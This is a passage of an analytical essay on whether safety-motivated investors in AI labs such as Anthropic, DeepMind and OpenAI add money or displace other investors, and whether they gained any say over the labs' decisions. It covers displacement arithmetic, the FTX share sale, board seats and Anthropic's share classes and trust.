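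Any single stake has a tiny effect. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a startup that spent $1 million on Anthropic's models in that period supplied 0.003% of the total, and part of that $1 million went to running the models for the startup rather than to research. Metaplanet's companies also vary widely in how much AI they are likely to buy, and a maker of cargo bikes may need very little. By this reasoning, buying shares in an application company is much less harmful than putting the same money into a small lab that is short of cash. But together, application companies make building general AI a business that can pay for itself.

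In theory, customers could use their spending to reward the more careful labs. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, so a threat to leave from one of them would matter. If a startup of the size that Metaplanet backs switched to another lab, it would barely affect the first lab's revenue.

### Companies that sell safety

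Some startups make AI safety itself the product, which ought to reduce the conflict between Tallinn's two goals. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Geordie AI, in London, sells companies software for securing and overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that Geordie AI had raised $30 million at a valuation of about $180 million.

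Ordinary venture capital firms supplied much of this money. Balderton Capital led Geordie's round and B Capital led Goodfire's. These investors evidently expect businesses to pay for AI that they can inspect and control, so the companies do not depend on people who fear extinction. Investors motivated by safety are more likely to make a difference earlier, when a startup has only an idea and its market is uncertain. Several small funds now invest at that stage.

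Ralston's Safe AI Fund gives each startup $100,000, weekly advice and introductions to larger investors. The terms appear in *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing on an effective altruism website. The money turns into shares at the startup's next funding round, at a price based on a company valuation of no more than $10 million, so the fund ends up with about 1% of the company or more, before dilution by that round. If new investors value the startup at $20 million, the fund gets roughly twice as many shares for its money as they do.

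Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, started its first fund in 2024 and invests only in AI assurance, meaning tools and services for checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. It took part in Goodfire's large funding round. DNV, a company that sets standards for safety-critical industries, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. One of that fund's first three investments was Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

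Lionheart Ventures, which invests in mental health technology as well as AI, had raised $10 million for its second fund by May 2026, according to F4 Fund. Goodfire raised fifteen times as much in one round. Halcyon, which is both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm, says in a Founder Lodge profile of its founder that it helped start more than 20 organisations in two years and then helped them raise over $300 million. That is the best result any of these funds can cite so far, but it measures money raised rather than profit or risk reduced, and the founders might have raised some of it without Halcyon.

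It is too early to judge the funds by their returns, since young companies usually take years to reach a sale or a listing. The funds' effect on safety will depend on what customers want. A business that buys Geordie's software wants its own agents to behave as intended, which is very different from preventing a lab from losing control of a far more capable system. Goodfire's research is more relevant to that problem, because methods for reading a model's internal workings could reveal dangerous aims. The same methods could also help developers make models more capable, and a company with investors to repay has good reason to sell them for both purposes.

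## Does a careful investor's money replace other money or add to it?

The leading research labs can usually raise money from ordinary investors, so a safety-motivated investor who joins a funding round may change who owns a lab without changing how much money it has. Tallinn wants his investments to have this effect, displacing money from investors who do not care about safety. He told Hsu in 2024 that his main constraint is to avoid accelerating the companies he invests in, so he is "always like a small investor".

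If a careful investor's money only replaces a venture capitalist's, the lab grows no faster. If some of it adds to the lab's total funding, keeping the investment small limits the harm.

### The arithmetic of displacement

If an investor puts a sum *I* into a company, and a fraction *d* of it displaces money that others would have supplied, the company ends up with *I* × (1 − *d*) more than it would otherwise have had. With an investment of $20 million, the company gains $10 million if *d* is 0.5, $1 million if *d* is 0.95, and nothing if *d* is 1.

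A small investment can add more money than a large one. Someone who puts $2 million into a startup that nobody else will fund adds the whole $2 million, while an investor who puts in $20 million at a *d* of 0.95 adds only $1 million. The fraction *d* can also be negative. If a respected investor's $20 million persuades others to put in $30 million that they would not have invested otherwise, the company gains $50 million, and *d* is −1.5.

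Even when an investment fully displaces other money in the long run, it can help the company by arriving sooner, and how much it helps depends on how close the company is to running out of cash. If the company would have raised the same $20 million from someone else eight weeks later and already has plenty of cash, the gain is roughly the interest for those eight weeks. At 10% a year that is about $300,000, the same as a *d* of 0.985. If the company has only four weeks of cash left, then without the early money it would have to stop hiring and renting computers for a month, or shut down.

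An extra bidder can also help the founders without increasing the amount the company raises. If competition between investors pushes the company's valuation from $400 million to $500 million, the founders can raise $100 million by selling 20% of the company instead of 25%, so they keep more of the ownership.

A venture capital firm displaced from one lab's funding round still has its money and may put it into a rival lab. Suppose a tenth of the displaced money goes to rivals. Of the $20 million at a *d* of 0.95, $1 million is new money for the first lab, and $1.9 million goes to its rivals. AI labs as a group gain $2.9 million, most of it outside the lab that the safety-motivated investor was watching. Nobody knows the right fraction, but venture firms that specialise in AI probably do not move into unrelated industries when they miss a deal.

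At full displacement the investor adds no capital, so any good has to come from what a more careful owner does with the shares, by influencing the company or giving away the profits. Below full displacement, the investor is also paying for a larger lab, and has to believe that a larger version of this lab is good. Tallinn has never been sure that it is, so he wants *d* to be high.

### Lessons from impact investing

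Most people who invest for social good want *d* to be low. In *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (2013), Paul Brest and Kelly Born distinguish the good a company does from the good an investor does by funding it. For example, a vaccine maker may save many lives but would have saved just as many without a given shareholder. In their view, an investor has an impact only if the company does more good, or does it better, than it would have without that investor. Economists call this condition additionality, and for money alone it is the 1 − *d* in the formula.

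Brest and Born doubt that investors who insist on a full market return usually meet the condition, since others would buy on the same terms. They allow for exceptions where markets work badly, for instance where ordinary investors lack information about a company or find the deal too small. They also count non-financial help, such as advice and contacts. By their standard, Tallinn's investment would have to make a difference through that non-financial help.

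In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied the opposite decision, refusing to own a company's shares, and how much it raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for supplying money. When objectors sell, other people have to hold more of the shares, and they want a slightly higher expected return for doing so. The increase depends on how much of the market's wealth the objectors own, how large the shunned companies are, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares behave much like others, the increase is small. Using realistic values, Berk and van Binsbergen found an effect too small to change what companies build. They advise people who care about what a company does to own its shares and vote.

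Their estimate describes large stock markets, where thousands of investors can step in. A startup may have only three or four serious bidders, and one refusal might cause its funding round to fail. But the reasoning applies to an oversubscribed round, in which investors offer more than the company wants to take. A company that seeks $100 million and has offers for $150 million can lose $50 million of those offers and still raise the full amount, so *d* is 1 for any investor in that round.

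*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, by Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp (2025), models how socially minded money can change the behaviour of a company that cannot borrow as much as it would like. Suppose ordinary investors will finance either 100 units of dirty production, at a profit of $1 each, or 60 units of clean production, at a profit of 95 cents each. The owner would earn $100 from dirty production and $57 from clean production, and so chooses the dirty method. A socially minded investor can then offer enough extra money to bring clean production to 110 units, on condition that the owner gives up the dirty method. The owner accepts, because clean production now earns $104.50.

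The offer works only if the business is short of money and the investor cares about the pollution whether or not they own part of the factory. Someone who cares only about avoiding personal involvement would not invest, and the factory would go on polluting. People who fear extinction from AI easily meet the requirement to care. But a lab with an oversubscribed round is not short of money, so its founders can reach the size they want without accepting anyone's conditions. Where a lab really is short of money, the model's solution is to make the cautious lab bigger, which Tallinn's rule is meant to prevent.

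Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth (2025) reach a related result in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, which compares investors who want to own good companies with investors who want to increase the total amount of good. For example, a profitable company might do 5 units of good and an unprofitable one 4. Commercial investors will fund the profitable company anyway, so an investor who buys it in order to own a good company just displaces a commercial buyer. An investor who cares about the total funds the unprofitable one, which adds 4 units of good that would not otherwise exist. This counts against putting safety money into a lab that venture capitalists want, unless owning a stake brings some other benefit. It better supports funding small safety startups that ordinary investors still consider too early.

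A careful investor's money therefore changes little in a popular lab's funding round, and withholding it would also change little. Oehmke and Opp's more hopeful result applies only when a company is short of money and an investor can impose terms, but the standard shares in Anthropic's early rounds came with no promise about how the company would develop AI.

### Was Anthropic's first round easy to fill?

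The main factual dispute is whether Anthropic's Series A was a popular round in this sense. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that without him and Moskovitz, the founders would "certainly" have raised as much money elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI.

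The founders' record supports him. According to Semafor, Amodei had been key to OpenAI's direction and had pushed forward the language models that led to ChatGPT. Investors interested in AI would have known that such a team was valuable.

Other evidence suggests that a careful investor's money replaces other money. Semafor's 2023 article *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers* described Anthropic as having gone from virtually unknown to one of the hottest companies in AI within months. By then, demand for shares in such startups exceeded supply, and Anthropic had just raised $750 million in venture money. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made investors much keener on AI, so the boom of 2023 is weak evidence about May 2021. Tallinn's comparison with other OpenAI offshoots is also weak evidence, unless they too raised their money before ChatGPT.

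Tallinn reportedly did not expect to profit, which complicates his claim that his money displaced other investors' money. For his money to have fully displaced theirs, some venture capitalist must have been willing to pay as much for shares that Tallinn thought would lose money or barely break even. This is possible, since he doubted the labs' business plans and may have thought other investors too hopeful, but it means his claim depends on optimism he did not share.

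If he is right that venture capitalists would have offered a better valuation, the founders gave up a little more of the company to get investors they preferred. It would also mean he paid less than the market price, whereas an investor who subsidises a good cause pays more.

Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety training programmes and wants AI development to stop, disputed this account in the same 2025 exchange. He argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. After Tallinn replied, Ellen granted that there was probably enough venture interest by then for the founders to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway. A *d* of 0.9 or more seems reasonable for a single investor in this round, though finding other investors might have delayed the founders by some weeks.

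### A small investor who led the round

Tallinn's rule about staying small is hard to reconcile with his leading the Series A in 2021. He told Hsu in 2024, "I never kind of like a major investor."

Published estimates give a rough idea of his share. CzechCrunch reports that Forbes valued his stake at $15.6 billion at the listing price, or about 188 million shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* confirms that the shares split ten for one in September 2026, so he would have held about 18.8 million of the old shares. Forbes thinks he invested $60 million. If he has sold no shares and paid Forge's prices of $2.57 in the first round and $11.23 in the second, he must have spent about $45 million in the first and $15 million in the second.

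On these figures, Tallinn supplied more than a third of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first round, for about 7% of the company. He supplied under 3% of the second round, which fits the rule much better, as does his 1% of DeepMind. The accuracy of these numbers depends on two Forbes estimates, and Forbes may have worked one out from the other. But even half of $45 million would have been a large part of the Series A.

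An investor's effect depends on whether they lead the round as well as on how much they invest. Others join on the lead investor's terms, partly because someone has already examined the company, so the lead's money can draw in more and push *d* below what it would be for a follower. If venture firms were ready to lead in Tallinn's place, his decision to lead changed little. If they were only willing to follow, it may have brought in part of the other $79 million, or brought it in sooner. Small followers can fairly say that the round would have been much the same without them, but that is harder for the lead investor to say.

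If *d* was 0.9 for Tallinn's $45 million, Anthropic had $4.5 million more than it would have had without him. By its listing, the company had raised about 31,000 times that amount in total. This ratio understates the effect of his money, because a company has to survive its first year to raise anything in its sixth. By June 2026, Anthropic's cash came to 80% of everything it had raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so a safety-motivated investor who bought new shares then would have given the company money it didn't need.

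Tallinn thinks it plausible, though he is unsure, that being able to point to "aligned" investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. A researcher unhappy with OpenAI's attitude to safety would want some sign that the new company would be different, and a lead investor known for fearing human extinction was such a sign. A venture capital firm could have replaced Tallinn's money but could not have given recruits that sign. But several of the founders had themselves left OpenAI over safety, which was stronger evidence for recruits than the list of shareholders. The investors' effect on recruitment was probably modest, but it may well have helped Anthropic more than the few million dollars of extra cash did, because a new lab depends so heavily on the first few dozen people it hires.

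### What if everyone had refused?

Ellen's more serious argument concerns what people worried about AI could have done as a group. He would have preferred that they agree not to help another lab get started. Anthropic might then have lost much of its support, from potential employees as well as investors.

A group of investors can add money to a company even when no single member does. Suppose that Anthropic wanted $124 million, that worried investors were offering all of it, and that venture firms would have supplied up to $100 million if asked. If one worried investor withheld $20 million, a venture firm would fill the gap. If all of them refused, the company would be $24 million short. Displacement, *d*, is therefore 1 for each investor acting alone but about 0.8 for the group. Each investor can correctly calculate that their own money makes no difference, but adding up those calculations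 misses the $24 million that the group contributes.

Tallinn wrote that the criticism of his investments is fair if one judges policies for everyone in a similar position rather than individual acts. He linked this idea to functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were determining the output of a reasoning process that others may share. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had declined to invest in Anthropic, did not want his refusal explained in those terms. He suspects that people reason too differently for one person's choice to determine anyone else's.

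The case for a joint refusal does not depend on that theory, though. The people concerned were few, and many of them knew each other, so they could have reached an agreement by talking. Tallinn, for example, had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky around the time he made it. The agreement might not have held, since Schmidt and perhaps others in the round had no known worry about extinction and no reason to join a boycott.

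Ellen also said that a boycott would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that its organisers would have lost their influence at the company and the profits. If venture firms could have supplied the whole sum, a boycott would have done this damage and achieved only a short delay. A boycott makes most sense if the founders relied heavily on hiring people who were worried about AI, or if venture money was scarcer in early 2021 than Tallinn remembers.

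Bankman-Fried's investment the following year is less likely to have replaced other money. His firms invested $500 million in Anthropic in the spring of 2022, before the boom. Anthropic raised similar sums from venture firms in 2023, and if they would not have paid that much sooner, his money came about a year early. An extra $500 million for that year would make a large difference to a lab that spends most of its funds on computing power. Another investor might have offered as much before 2023, but of all the purchases by people who said they worried about AI, this one is the most likely to have enlarged a lab.

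### What happened to the FTX shares

Displacement also has to last, because an investor who keeps a careless owner out for two years and then sells to one has improved the company's ownership for only those two years. The shares that Bankman-Fried's firms bought can be used to test whether displacement lasts, because their change of ownership was public.

The firms at first owned 13.56% of Anthropic, but dilution had cut their stake to about 7.8% by 2024, according to Мінфін's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on reports by Reuters and Decrypt. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its administrators' duty to creditors prevented them from considering a buyer's views on extinction. Semafor reported that in 2023 FTX's bankers were offering the shares to investors and debating whether to hold some back in case the price rose. In February 2024 the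 court let FTX choose when to sell, and ABI, a bankruptcy trade body, noted that Amazon and Google had each promised Anthropic billions in the meantime.

The administrators sold in two stages.

| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds | Buyers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | about $30 | $884 million | ATIC, Jane Street, Fidelity funds |
| May to June 2024 | 15 million | $30 | $452 million | G Squared, Fund FG-BLU |

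The largest buyer in March was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which bought about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links the company to Mubadala, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, a trading firm, spent nearly $100 million, and funds run by Fidelity spent $44 million. Unchained adds that Jane Street's head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, bought $20 million of shares for himself, and that the venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, also bought shares.

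More than a dozen hedge funds and investment firms took part in the second sale, in which G Squared, a venture capital manager, bought 4.5 million shares for $135 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two sales brought in $1.34 billion.

BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* gives total proceeds of around $800 million, which cannot be right, because the March sale alone brought in more. The figure is close to FTX's profit, which was $836 million after subtracting its original $500 million investment.

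None of the named buyers has a documented aim of reducing the risks of AI. The Ford Foundation is a charity, but it presumably bought the shares as an investment for its endowment. About two years after Bankman-Fried's firms bought the 44.5 million shares, almost all of them went to the kind of investor Tallinn had hoped to keep out. The block was more than twice as large as Tallinn's own estimated holding.

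The resale left Anthropic's own finances unchanged. So when a careful investor buys new shares, the company keeps the cash whatever happens to the investor, but the careful ownership can end if the investor goes bankrupt, dies, changes their mind or needs the money.

The administrators' timing was expensive. After the ten-for-one split, the FTX block would have been 445 million shares, worth about $43 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Мінфін cautions that later dilution would have reduced this, but the calculation already allows for dilution, which does not change the number of shares a holder has. Мінфін is right that a holder of that many shares would have faced a lock-up and tax, and would have pushed the price down by selling. Even so, a safety-motivated buyer with $1.34 billion in 2024 could have kept other investors from buying any of the block and made a large profit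 for safety work.

Venture capital firms displaced from Anthropic's first round soon invested anyway, only at a higher price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two firms' stakes were worth about $25 billion each after the listing, well above the estimate for Tallinn.

Tallinn's shares will probably also pass to other owners, though more slowly. He can keep a careless owner out of his part of Anthropic only while he holds the shares, but to spend their value on safety he has to sell them or give them to someone who will sell them. If they are sold on a stock exchange, anyone who pays the market price can buy them.

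## Do worried shareholders get a say in what a lab does?

If a popular lab could have raised most of a careful investor's money elsewhere, the investor has to do some good by influencing the lab as an owner. An owner can vote, sit on the board, set conditions when shares change hands, or talk to the people in charge. People worried about AI have tried each of these at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They got promises and board seats and had many conversations, but there is little public evidence that they changed a lab's major decisions.

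### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to improve it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most switched to lorries, so the railways lost their loudest critics, and public money covered the lost fares. Hirschman thought that voice works best when people can leave and the organisation would suffer if they did.

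An early investor in a private lab can hardly make that threat, because the shares are hard to sell and selling them to someone else takes no money from the lab. The investor can refuse to join the next funding round, but a lab with other eager investors can easily replace the money. Tallinn's rule of staying small makes his threat even weaker, so he has to rely on persuading founders who would lose almost nothing by ignoring him.

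Votes could give a shareholder more power than that. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales modelled companies that harm outsiders. In their model, exit means selling the shares or boycotting the products, and voice means voting for the company to behave better. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to prevent $50 million of harm, a net gain to society of $40 million. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would lose $1,000. If she cares about a stranger's dollar one ten-thousandth as much as her own, the $40 million gain is worth $4,000 to her, so she votes for the spending.

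If most shareholders are even slightly altruistic, voting leads to the better outcome. Selling generally doesn't, because less scrupulous buyers replace many of the sellers. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they win every vote, so selling does more good than voting, though usually not enough.

The calculation looks even easier for extinction, since a selfish shareholder would die too. But it assumes that shareholders agree about the harm, and investors in AI disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is. It also assumes that a majority of shareholders can bind the company, which is sometimes true. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because much larger funds voted for its candidates. Founders can prevent this by keeping most of the votes for themselves, as Anthropic's have done.

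### DeepMind's ethics board

A company's owners have the most bargaining power just before they sell it, because the buyer needs their agreement. Tallinn took part in talks at that stage as a DeepMind director, and wrote in Newsweek that they led to the promise of an ethics board as a precondition of the sale to Google. That promise is the clearest success that any safety-motivated investor has reported.

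It's hard to know how much credit he deserves. His stake was too small to hold up the sale, so the condition needed the founders' support. They might have asked for an ethics board without any prompting from an investor, since one of them, Shane Legg, had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI before DeepMind existed.

The board achieved very little. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), it met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Hassabis, Google co-founder Larry Page, Eric Schmidt and the technology investor Reid Hoffman attended. Musk thought the exercise was a sham. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which Hoffman also supported. Two people meant to help oversee DeepMind were now backing a competitor, which gave Google a good reason not to share its plans with them again.

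DeepMind's leaders tried for years to gain more independence from Google. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. By then DeepMind had little to bargain with, since Google owned it and supplied its money and computers.

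Tallinn wrote that the ethics board "ultimately failed", though the promise had felt like progress at the time. The promise was hard to enforce because, once Google had paid, the outside shareholders were gone and the founders were Google employees who could complain or resign. A stronger condition would have given some outside body a power that Google could not take back, such as a veto over certain uses of the technology. Google would presumably have paid less for a company with that restriction, or refused to buy it.

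### The OpenAI grant and its board seat

Open Philanthropy received no shares for its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, but Karnofsky got a board seat. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from working with OpenAI rather than from the money itself, partly because this gave it a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work in those two areas.

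Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board looked cheap, at about 3% of the $1 billion that other donors had pledged. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had worked at GiveWell, saw this as a warning sign. In *An OpenAI Board Seat Is Surprisingly Expensive* (2017), he argued that if OpenAI was giving up a seat for money it barely needed, it must be getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. On this view, Open Philanthropy got the seat mainly by lending its reputation, and the less OpenAI needed the money, the more it was relying on that reputation. The same reasoning applies to an investor like Tallinn, whose presence in a funding round may be worth more to a lab than his money.

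Open Philanthropy had plenty of access to OpenAI before the grant. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He could discuss safety with senior researchers at home, so the grant mainly added a vote.

How Karnofsky used his seat on OpenAI's board is mostly unknown, because the board's votes are not public. During his term, OpenAI published a charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that was close to building general AI first. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* credits Amodei with writing most of the charter. OpenAI also set up a company that could take investors' money, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. A safety-minded director might have strengthened the charter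 or softened the terms of the investment, but there is no public record of Karnofsky doing either. He left the board in 2021.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said they had lost confidence in him, but did not accuse him of a particular safety failure. They had the legal right to fire him and no duty to make money for investors. Altman returned five days later, and Toner soon left the board.

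Time attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to the staff, more than 700 of whom threatened to leave. What Microsoft and the employees could withhold mattered more than the directors' votes. A small investor who has already paid for their shares has nothing comparable to withhold.

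The affair also worried Anthropic's investors, but their fear was the opposite of Tallinn's. They feared that a board might put its mission ahead of the value of their shares. Time reports that they and the company's customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

### A director in Tallinn's place

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and could have had a vote on its board. He said on Hsu's podcast that he turned the seat down because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to reduce risks from AI and other technologies. The institute has campaigned to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. Directors owe loyalty to their company, so Tallinn could hardly have sat on Anthropic's board while lobbying governments to stop its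 main business.

Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had recommended, served on Anthropic's board until May 2024, so one of the company's few directors was someone Tallinn trusted. But Muehlhauser had the same legal duties as any other director, and could not vote on a shareholder's instructions or freely pass on what he heard. His votes are not public. His appointment may have mattered in ways that outsiders cannot see, which is one of the main reasons to be careful about concluding that Tallinn had no influence.

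In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic did not sign. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed and said "Plan A failed," meaning his attempt to steer AI by investing in it. He complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private worry and their public avoidance of any steps that would address the problem.

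The letter's request was a large one, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind. Its organisers did not really expect the labs to comply. Tallinn told Hsu that they chose six months partly to make it obvious that no pause could happen without government intervention. Anthropic's refusal therefore does not show that it would have ignored a smaller request. But signing would not have obliged Anthropic to pause alone, and Tallinn still could not get its public support, even though he had led its first funding round.

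By April 2026 Tallinn was claiming even less influence. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, Tallinn answered "not directly". He said each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company and its board grew, and decisions came so fast that he found them hard to follow from outside San Francisco. Hsu thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat, but Tallinn did not confirm it. Hsu's remark is poor evidence that the seat exists, because he had prepared for the interview by asking an AI about the investment.

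Tallinn said in the same interview that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He sees his role as helping good things along. This is still a kind of influence, because a manager who already wants to be careful may find it useful to have an important investor who agrees. But he said in Newsweek that although the companies he invested in had always had sympathetic employees, the companies' constraints left those employees little room to act.

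He does not seem to need shares to be heard, either. He had regular meetings at OpenAI while owning none of it, and he has stayed on good terms with Hassabis long after selling his DeepMind shares to Google. By the time of the Hsu interview, he had not spoken to Altman for about two years, so a stake may help maintain a relationship. But it is just as likely that they lost touch because his main ties at OpenAI were to the people who left to start Anthropic.

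Anthropic's plans show no sign that Tallinn influenced its general direction. Recursive self-improvement is what first made him afraid of AI, but according to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus presents it as central to the business and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

Anthropic's prospectus divides its shares into five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions.

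| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, an entity that the seven founders run | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |
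| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Each founder still at the company has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on shareholder proposals and on the election of any directors the trust does not choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An activist who wanted to repeat Engine No. 1's success would therefore need the founders' support, however many outside shareholders agreed.

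The founders also own ordinary shares. Dario Amodei has about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, and figures in Financial Express show that each of the other six held almost as many shares as he did in September 2026. Together the seven have a little over a fifth of the class. If they all voted all their shares the same way, they would control about 61% of the general vote. Tallinn's estimated 188 million shares, if they are Class A, carry slightly more than 1% of that vote.

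This gap can only grow when the company issues new shares, because Tallinn's vote is not protected from dilution. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says that dilution does not reduce the founders' special vote.

Outside votes could be decisive in one situation. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus. For example, if the founders deadlocked over a safety proposal backed by 60% of the other votes, the Class F share would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. This will be rare, because with seven founders voting, a deadlock requires at least one to abstain or leave.

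Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Unlike shareholders, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In December 2023, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust elected one of five directors. It can now choose most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust still cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

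The trust's usefulness for safety depends on who the trustees are. Christiano was one of the first, but he and the other AI safety expert have both left. In 2026 Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, listed the remaining trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought they might represent concerns about foreign policy and the economy well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. thezvi similarly considers the trust a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

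According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products, which could be valuable. But neither man is an AI safety researcher, and a shareholder could not appoint one to the committee.

Others can overrule the trustees. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's. The key difference was that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors held a power of termination. thezvi reads the later prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who has pledged a lot may have more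 say over the trust than a much richer outside investor.

Ordinary shareholders will not gain control when the founders retire. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

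Whether this makes AI safer depends on the people in control. The Straits Times points to Meta, whose founder also holds most of the votes. For years Meta resisted proposals from shareholders who wanted it to take more care over child safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Anthropic's founders have a much stronger record of concern about their product, but their structure would work equally well against shareholders who thought the founders were being reckless.

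### Did early investors make this structure possible?

Tallinn may have influenced Anthropic by accepting limits on his own power. A venture firm leading the first round would probably have wanted a board seat, and it might have objected to a trust that would eventually choose most of the directors. Tallinn took no seat and recommended someone who shared his concerns. Bankman-Fried's firms then bought non-voting shares. With these investors, the founders had time to design the trust before they needed much larger sums from people who cared mainly about profit.

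The early shareholders probably also had to approve the trust. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a company normally needs its shareholders to approve a charter amendment before it can create a new class of shares. The trust's special shares date from 2023, when investors from the first two rounds still owned a large part of the company. But there is no public account of Tallinn or Moskovitz proposing the trust or making it a condition of their investment, and the founders' experience at OpenAI gave them plenty of reason to think of it themselves.

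Commercial investors also accepted very little control. Google and Amazon invested billions of dollars in shares without ordinary votes. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, joined the board after her firm led a round in 2023, but the trust still went ahead. The founders' special share was added later still, in a revised draft of the prospectus, when large funds and technology companies had supplied nearly all of Anthropic's money. Legal 500 found that the first draft did not include the share and left control with the trust.

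By 2026, though, investors were so eager for Anthropic's shares that they would have accepted almost any terms. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of what investors would have accepted in 2021, when the company had no product and a lead investor could have asked for more. Tallinn and the others probably made the trust somewhat easier to set up, perhaps bringing it forward by a year or two. They deserve little credit for the founders' control, which many technology companies have arranged without investors who worry about extinction.

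If worried shareholders did help, they also helped reduce their own influence. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, who include Tallinn. If four of the seven founders disagree with him about a danger, he cannot outvote them on any general matter, even with the support of every other outside investor.

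## Can backing several teams change which one reaches advanced AI first?

An investor who cannot outvote a lab's founders can still choose which labs to fund. The investor could help a careful team get far enough ahead to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, as Hassabis once planned to do at DeepMind. Or the investor could buy a stake in every likely winner. If the same people own all the labs, they gain little when one lab beats another, and the labs have less reason to rush.

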